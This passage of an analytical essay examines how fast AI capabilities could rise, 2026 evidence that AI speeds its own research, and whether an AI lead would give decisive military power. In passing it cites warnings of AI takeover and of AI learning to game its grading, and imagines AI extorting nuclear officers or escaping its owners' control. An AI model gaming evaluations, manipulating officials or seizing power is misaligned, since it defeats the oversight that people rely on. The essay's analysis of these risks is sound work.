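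Christiano's reply weakens the comparison but doesn't refute it, because an AI can learn from almost everything people have written without having to wait for a culture to accumulate. A system that became able to use all that knowledge well might advance in a few years as far as humans did in thousands. Language models already use it to some extent, and each generation has done so somewhat better than the last, as one would expect if he is right.

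### Thresholds of usefulness

Capability can improve steadily while usefulness jumps. The range of aircraft, for example, grew gradually until they could cross the Atlantic non-stop. Similarly, an AI that can do nine-tenths of a job might not replace any workers until it can do the rest, and then it might replace all of them. By then it would probably be superhuman at some parts of the job, because its weakest skill had held it back. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive alone everywhere, so cycling could suddenly become safer when they appear.

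AI Impacts objects that a machine rarely has to replace a person all at once. People can use an unfinished machine for the parts it does well, so much of the benefit comes early. For example, many ordinary cars already brake automatically for cyclists. The objection is weaker when passing work between people and machines is slow, since one human step can hold up everything else. But even if a process speeds up greatly when its last human step is automated, earlier automation also brings large gains. By the bottleneck formula, automating 90% of the work can make it up to ten times as fast, and automating 99% up to a hundred times.

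Some people expect a jump because software is easy to copy. Once a company has trained one human-level AI, it could run many copies almost immediately. AI Impacts answers that these would replace copies of a slightly worse system already running everywhere. Copying can amplify a jump that has another cause, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

### AI that improves AI

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, so the reactor's power doubled about every two minutes. If the figure had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out.

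*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold for AI. Progress begins to amplify itself when an improvement raises future research productivity by more than the growing difficulty of further progress lowers it. This could happen at any level of intelligence, even below that of people, and an AI smarter than people might not start the process.

Positive feedback alone therefore does little to show that AI capabilities will rise suddenly. AI Impacts points out that such feedback is common and very rarely goes fast or far enough to dominate events. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites François Chollet among the critics who expect diminishing returns or other basic constraints to prevent an intelligence explosion. In a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted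 that self-improvement would begin at any distinct moment. Computers already help people design computers, and AI is likely to take over research one task at a time.

The philosopher David Thorstad stresses in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas get harder to find. To keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years, the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Over that period, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort still produced roughly five doublings of density. At that rate of return, progress would have accelerated if chips had been able to do all the research themselves.

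### How the feedback model works

Economists express this condition with a single number, *r*, the returns to research. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of computers can do with it, and let *K* be all the research that anyone has done so far. The model assumes that

*A* is proportional to *K*^*r*

Doubling *K* then multiplies *A* by 2^*r*. To double *A*, researchers have to multiply *K* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

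time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes a little over four and the third takes three. The times add up to only about 20 months however many doublings there are, so the model predicts infinite capability by then. It would stop applying before that because of physical limits. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and at *r* = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last.

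Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* stresses that this threshold of *r* = 1 assumes a constant stock of computers. If companies keep adding computers, progress need not slow when *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.5, for example, the model implies that software would eventually improve at the same percentage rate as the stock of computers grows.

### Estimates of the returns to research

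Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated one estimate and collected others by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last two columns of the table give the formula's results for each central estimate.

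| Estimate | Central *r* | Range | Each doubling takes | Years for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 10.3 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 times | 4.1 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 times | 3.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 times | 2.9 |
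| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 times | 1.7 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) are more confident that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and put *r* between 1 and 4. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good, so even the estimate for chess implies very rapid change over a decade. The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r*. If that doubling took five years instead of six months, every figure in the last column would be ten times as large.

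Tadepalli's estimate of *r* shows how uncertain the inputs are. He combined several measures of how quickly the computing needed for a given result has fallen, and estimated that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Over the same period, research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates gives an *r* of 1.07. But the laboratories also gave researchers far more computers for experiments. If computing power grew faster than staff, so did total research effort, and the true *r* is lower. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree about an explosion mainly because earlier work used flawed data and models.

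Tadepalli also questions the assumption that AI will do all the research. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides progress into efficiency, which is how much research a computer can do on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

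In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans eventually limit progress, and if only capability improves, companies have to spread the same computers over more and more tasks. Capability seems to be improving fast enough, while efficiency progress is close to the threshold. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns against reading this as its probability, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

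### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If AI multiplied the number of ideas by a thousand while the number of computers stayed the same, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones, so the dispute is about how much thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reached opposite answers with two models. In the first, researchers and computing power were strong substitutes, so a shortage of computers would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion. The second accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, and extra thinking achieved very little without extra computers. The answer depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large systems. Tadepalli's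 model cannot settle this because it includes the computers that run AI researchers but not those that run their experiments.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that recent events have ruled out the strongest bottleneck theories. One company's progress appears to have doubled in speed because AI supplied more research labour, while its computing power did not grow any faster. But METR's published finding about computing growth is about computing power used for training, so Davidson's inference also requires that computing power for experiments did not grow faster. He thinks a computing bottleneck could appear later, and that some improvements may work only at scales nobody has tried yet.

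### Fast progress without a jump

People can expect enormous change without expecting a discontinuity. Hanson, who rejected Yudkowsky's scenario of a runaway project, estimated that the human economy had doubled roughly every 225,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years since industrialisation. These transitions sped up growth by factors of about 250 and 60. Another transition on that scale would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson expected much of the world economy to share in such a boom.

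*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by adding up research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's grows hundreds of times faster. Suppose humans supply 100 units of effort every year, while AI starts at one unit and grows tenfold each year. The total goes from 101 to 110, then to 200 and then to 1,100. AI's growth rate never changes, but anyone watching only the total would see it rise by about 9% in the first year and 450% in the third. This calculation assumes that a unit of AI effort can replace a unit of human effort, which Tadepalli's example of Radford and the students calls into question.

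A test for ten-year discontinuities is also a poor way to warn of danger in a field that moves this fast, because AI could become extremely dangerous without ever making a jump that large. Epoch AI's index of benchmarks had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's report *OpenAI's AI agents already do 46% of short research tasks on their own* (2026, in Russian). Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks AI can complete. A ten-year jump would therefore be about 140 points, or 28 doublings, which would take a system from four-hour tasks to tasks that take a person more than 100,000 years.

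Christiano's own views show that continuous progress is not very reassuring. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that companies reward AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and that AI is learning to game the grading. Garfinkel has pointed out that gradual progress gives people a chance to find such problems in weaker systems first. But people also need time to fix them, and three years may not be enough.

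### Acceleration in 2026

By late 2026, self-improvement had been measured inside three leading companies. The largest effect appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks that METR's staff spent with Anthropic's internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought that AI had probably caused most of it.

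Two years of progress in one year is a jump of only one year by AI Impacts' measure. That pace would still matter a great deal if it continued, but outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that the details could give others a road map for going faster.

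The result also depends on how METR analysed the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Naam suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

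Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI* (2026, in Spanish). The answers could be consistent with a twofold acceleration, because the company's research would go about twice as fast overall if AI made about 55% of it 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest. But the employees may be wrong, since the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

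METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that does not rely on people's impressions. Researchers gave each participant eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was only a pilot, and the task had a clear numerical goal, which is where AI tends to do best.

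The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) suggest rapid but uneven progress. Between March and October, the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46%. In October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revealed that its agents already complete almost half of research tasks* (2026, in Spanish), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Those researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some had worked out ideas in conversation with the company's coding tool.

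OpenAI's agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. Yet iXBT reports that progress since August 2025, on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, was 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14. The extra work may have come too recently to affect finished models, or bottlenecks may have kept much of it from speeding progress. Reliability is another constraint, as Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

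Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate up to October, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

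The index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but both could be right. AI's contribution may have grown since October. AI may also have kept the trend from slowing, much as the chip industry needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of improvement. A steady trend therefore doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing.

Even a confirmed doubling of speed would not show that the process can sustain itself, since a better tool can speed up research once and then have no further effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computers, each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Its rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%. Over ten points, 15% compounds to a fourfold increase and 9% to a 2.4-fold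 one. The paper says this gain has been rising, and its estimate dates from September, before METR reported on Anthropic. It also warns that AI could improve quickly at optimising AI systems without improving as much at other valuable work.

Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before METR's report, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He thinks full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration.

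### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by exploring. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

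AI Impacts' method cannot measure how many years ahead of trend these scores are, because the test was new and had no earlier trend. Scores near zero can also hide progress, since a system may get steadily better at the early parts of puzzles before it can finish any. Part of the rise comes from how people connect a model to the test. OpenAI reports that two settings, one of which let the earlier GPT-5.6 keep its previous reasoning, raised that model's score, and the setup alone accounts for the difference between 70.3% and 100%.

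AI Impacts argues that if a new technology starts at a high level on something important, some broader and older measure should jump too. The closest older measure to ARC-AGI-3 is the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% a year and a half later. The record was about 16% in July 2025 and just over 50% that December, so it rose very quickly but over several models. Scores on the broad capability indexes also began to rise faster at Anthropic and slightly faster at OpenAI, without a sudden jump. The leap on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore better evidence of fast progress than of a discontinuity. Even so, anyone who concluded from a score below 1% in March 2026 that AI was years away from solving such puzzles was proved wrong within eight months.

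## Whether a lead in AI would give decisive power

Fast progress in AI gives a country no power over a rival that is progressing just as fast. People who expect AI to give its owner decisive power therefore assume that the owner will have a lead over its rivals, and many of them think a short lead would be enough.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will finish before its nearest rival begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. A project that finished alone might be able to form what Bostrom calls a singleton. Amadori and colleagues quote his definition of a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

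Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of only months could be decisive, because systems might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how automated research could produce a decade of AI development in a year. At that pace, a developer that automated its research six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress, at the old rate, before the rival automated. The rival would then need another six months to match that progress.

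If a rival is six months behind on the same path, it reaches each level of capability six months after the leader did, even if both are accelerating and the gap in capability widens. Research alone can make the lead permanent only if the rival is on a slower path, for example because it has fewer chips. Otherwise the leader has to use its six months to stop the rival.

### From a lead to a monopoly

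Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of advantage that new weapons might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue its enemies without touching their nuclear weapons, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their power grids and other critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the nuclear threat as well. AI might help a country track submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough to destroy them all, or improve missile defence enough to stop whatever survived.

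Aschenbrenner expects the larger advantage. He imagines mouse-sized drones that slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Those who share his view think the winner could then use or threaten force to shut down every other AI programme. Robotic police and constant surveillance might also make the winning government impossible to overthrow.

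Hendrycks and colleagues think such a monopoly is possible but oppose any attempt to win one. They expect rivals to sabotage the leader's data centres before it succeeds, by hacking or even with missiles, and they want governments to make that threat explicit so that nobody tries. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out the Spaniards' tens of thousands of native allies.

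The argument assumes that the owner can control the system. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect AI to cause human extinction largely accept this forecast of its power but think nobody will be able to control it. If nobody can, winning the race would give decisive power to the AI instead of its owner.

Leads in AI have so far lasted months, at least in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, although AISI does not know whether open models will match the larger jumps that followed. A lead of this length is too short for most military procurement, but Aschenbrenner thinks it might be enough to give decisive power.

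### Unpredictable opponents and prepared defences

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose in war, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. If a general tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes, an enemy who can block only one will guess wrong half the time, however intelligent it is. The chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is about 3%. Weisiger also thinks that an AI could have found Germany's best gamble in 1940, but that attacking through the Ardennes would still have been a gamble.

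How much this limits AI depends on whether war is more like a guessing game or like chess. Nobody can beat an opponent who chooses at random in a guessing game, but a person who picks chess openings by coin toss can still lose every game to a computer that plays better from any opening. Randomness therefore protects a defender only if the attacker has no good answer to some of the available choices. People who expect AI far beyond human ability think it would have a good answer to all of them. It might watch both roads at once and react within seconds, or have enough drones to block both.

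Weisiger's argument about defences is harder to answer with intelligence alone. Modern weapons are so destructive that armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AI that could simulate the battle perfectly would find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses might still be heavy. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar guess in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He expects better surveillance and targeting to help defenders more than attackers, since attackers have to cross open ground.

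Aschenbrenner would answer that he is predicting new weapons, not cleverer use of existing ones. He compares this to an army of 1900 fighting one with a century of further inventions, and trenches would not protect it against an atomic bomb. This is a good answer if the new weapons exist in large numbers. Otherwise, the attacker still has to get through the defences with roughly what both sides already have.

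Weisiger also expects the first military AI systems to have blind spots that enemies would find and exploit. This premise applies mainly to early systems, because an AI far more capable than people would by definition make fewer basic mistakes. However, its owner might not be able to confirm this before a war.

### Nuclear forces

Fearon doubts that AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do that, a country would need either a first strike that reliably destroyed the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

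A first strike can be unlikely to destroy a whole nuclear arsenal even if it is very likely to destroy each weapon. Suppose a country keeps 200 nuclear weapons in separate places and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰), and on average two survive. For a 95% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need about a 99.97% chance of destroying each one. Decoys make this harder, since nine convincing copies of every real launcher would give the attacker ten times as many targets.

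These figures assume that each weapon survives or fails independently. A flaw in the command network might disable all of them at once, which is one reason people who expect dominance emphasize hacking so much. Fearon answers that countries already keep nuclear systems largely disconnected from outside networks and could isolate them further. Disabling the command system would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender repaired the system. Shared flaws can also hurt the attacker, since an AI that falls for one type of decoy might make the same mistake everywhere.

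Fearon's most important objection is that nobody could test the plan. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together the first time, against an enemy who was trying to deceive them. An AI might estimate a 99% chance of success, but the country that owned it would have no record of similar attacks to check the estimate against, and would be risking its own cities if it relied on that estimate.

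Missile defence raises the same problem of independence. If one interceptor stops a missile 90% of the time, four would in theory let through only one missile in 10,000. But a missile that evades the first interceptor by changing course will probably evade the other three. Fearon adds that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defence. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that if AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move them to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

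Those who expect superintelligence reply that it could find the torpedoes and the submarines in the lakes too. Fearon responds to one such suggestion, that AI would detect every smuggled bomb, by saying that this "would really be something". He compares the discussion to a game whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if AI can do anything physics allows, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all such research at once. Racing to build it would then be foolish, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

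That is a fair complaint about unlimited claims, but it doesn't show where the limits are. A physicist in 1900 would have had good reasons to dismiss a bomb that could destroy a city. Fearon intends his argument to cover superintelligence, and some of it does. No AI can predict a coin toss if it can't get the information it needs, or test a plan just by reasoning about it. His claim that defenders will always find another way to deliver a bomb is less certain, because he compares today's ideas for evasion with a future ability to search. Forecasters who thought the bomber would always get through made the opposite mistake by comparing future attackers with existing defences.

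Fearon admits one exception. He is not sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or extort the people who control nuclear weapons. He thinks AI is unlikely to persuade whole populations of one opinion, but an attacker would not need to do that. Blackmailing or deceiving a few dozen officers is a much smaller task, and human spies have sometimes managed something like it.

The argument that a lead in AI would give decisive power is also weak on timing. Fearon concedes that AI could make a first strike against today's nuclear forces more likely to succeed, but he expects the threatened country to respond, at a speed that depends on its politics and organisations. A rival that waited until the leader had superintelligence might have only months to respond. But decoys, stricter isolation of command systems and better-hidden launchers don't require superintelligence, so a government could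 start on them years earlier.

If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, economic superiority matters less than it used to. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it, and American pressure has not stopped its nuclear programme. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a much stronger one.

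Fearon's argument does not rule out dominance in conflicts that stay below the nuclear level. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power may not be willing to risk its cities for an ally or a distant island. Fearon accepts that whoever first uses AI well on the battlefield might seize such territory, and suggests that better targeting could help in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He calls this nothing particularly new in the history of military technology, but it could be decisive for the people who live there.

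### Factories and occupied countries

In *The Path of Most Resistance*, security researcher Erin Dumbacher (2025) groups advanced AI with radio and the internet as information technologies that have military effects only when people connect them to hardware. Weisiger adds that armies in a war between equals destroy each other's equipment so quickly that the rate of resupply would limit even a superhuman commander. Fearon suspects that AI would bring the largest military benefit to the country that used it to make its arms industry far more efficient, a change that would involve thousands of decisions among people with conflicting interests.

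Aschenbrenner expects AI to remove this limit by running factories that build more factories, and he thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. If the leader's economy grew by 30% a year and an equally large rival's by 3%, the leader's would be about 1.6 times as large after two years and ten times as large after ten. Growth like that would eventually let the leader overwhelm any rival that lacked nuclear weapons, but a lead of six months would end long before then. A quick victory would have to come from weapons that need little new industry, or from factories that multiply far faster than 30% a year. An AI well beyond human ability might design such factories, but people and existing machines would have to build the first ones.

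A country can also win a war and still not get what it wants afterwards. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, and that a lack of military power was not the reason. He thinks AI propaganda could even strengthen resistance, because people would distrust any message that suited the occupier.

This premise seems less likely than Fearon's to hold if AI far exceeds human ability. Past occupiers gave up largely because they were losing lives and money, and because they depended on local officials and police who might change sides. Robots would reduce the occupier's casualties and would not need to be won over. Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent, with lie detection that hardly ever fails. A leader that only wanted to prevent others from building AI would not have to govern them, but it would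 need to find and close every serious project, including those in countries with nuclear weapons.

The leader might also decide not to use its advantage, as the United States did with its atomic monopoly. Bostrom discussed that case and suggested that human leaders hold back because they dislike risk, doubt that they will succeed and need other people's cooperation. A superintelligence acting on its own goals might have none of those reasons, but people who owned one and directed it would still have most of them, unless they trusted its estimate of their chances of success.

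### Hacking as a test

Hacking is the best available test of the claim that a lead in AI would bring dominance, because it needs no new factories and AI can already do much of it. Weisiger considers it the field where advanced AI is most likely to far outperform people. But he notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to use every tool available.

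AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the most striking result so far. Zero Energy simulates a well-protected company network whose designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. AISI gave each model a goal and no further help. The table takes the number of runs from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

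| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. As recently as April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The forecast about Zero Energy therefore underestimated AI progress, as the superforecasters' predictions about mathematics had.

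The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no security staff or defensive AI responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to break into. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real companies' networks.

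Twelve successes in 12 runs are also limited evidence of reliability. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12, and every run was against the same network. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a larger budget or help from an expert could improve them. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the result a significant step up but, Help Net Security reports, warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team.

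Tests on real software show a smaller advance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports how models did on problems of four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy problems, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any of the "elite" problems. Both did better on hard problems than on medium ones, so the labels are at best a rough guide to how difficult the problems are for AI.

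The earlier alarm over Mythos had a similar basis. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding them in practice. Seven months is a tiny discontinuity, but about as long as the lead that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive.

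OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Zero Energy is close to the second description, apart from the setup error and the missing defenders.

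Even a model that met this definition would not necessarily give its owner decisive power. Suppose a country depends on 100 separate networks and an attacker disables 90 of them at once. The country may be unable to function if the networks run its power grid, but if they control its nuclear weapons, the ten that still work may be enough for retaliation. The evidence from 2026 therefore makes subnuclear dominance more plausible but does little to support a strategic monopoly. Fearon thinks that if only one country could find all its enemy's intrusions while disabling the enemy's communications, its conventional forces could gain a great deal, at least in the short run. He doesn't know whether that is realistic.

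### Attackers who can skip the slow steps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but they accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that this delay doesn't protect anyone from misuse. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor say the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

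A sudden gain in AI removes one of the main obstacles to sudden harm, but not to conquest. A group can shut down a port as soon as it has a capable enough model, but a government that wants to exploit the shutdown still needs ships, trained crews and a plan, which take as long to prepare as before.

Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders can keep up with attackers if they have the same tools. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because a company can examine its own systems more thoroughly than an outsider can. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions have been painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government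 agencies at real risk.

In October 2026, researchers using AI models from OpenAI and Google found flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, before attackers did. But the news leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. Many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before website owners had installed the fixes. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

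That outcome fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but it is only one case and covers just the first few days after the fixes came out. It also involved software that thousands of experts watch and can update quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about critical infrastructure, where operators often run old software and are slow to install fixes. An AI that found flaws in such systems could leave their owners exposed for months, even if the owners had an equally good AI.

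If attackers can use AI without reorganising anything, the leader's weaker rivals can too. Kapoor and Narayanan think other states can match the best models within months and that open-weight models are not far behind. A rival or a criminal gang would then soon be able to damage the leader's infrastructure in the same way that the leader can damage a rival's. Fearon expects AI to spread destructive power to small groups more than it concentrates power in one state, and is especially concerned about biological weapons. In that case, a country's ability to withstand attacks might matter more than a few months' lead. RAND researchers argue that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they are more resilient.

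People who expect superintelligence reply that a lead of months is short for a company selling a model, but an attacker who acts during those months doesn't care who catches up afterwards. This works only if the first attack prevents the rival from catching up or retaliating, which brings the argument back to nuclear weapons.

### Acting on a belief in decisive AI

Governments will have to act before anyone knows whether a lead in AI would give decisive power. The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that the risk of war depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. A government that expects a rival to gain complete dominance may attack first, even if the rival's AI would never have worked as feared. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought waiting would be worse.

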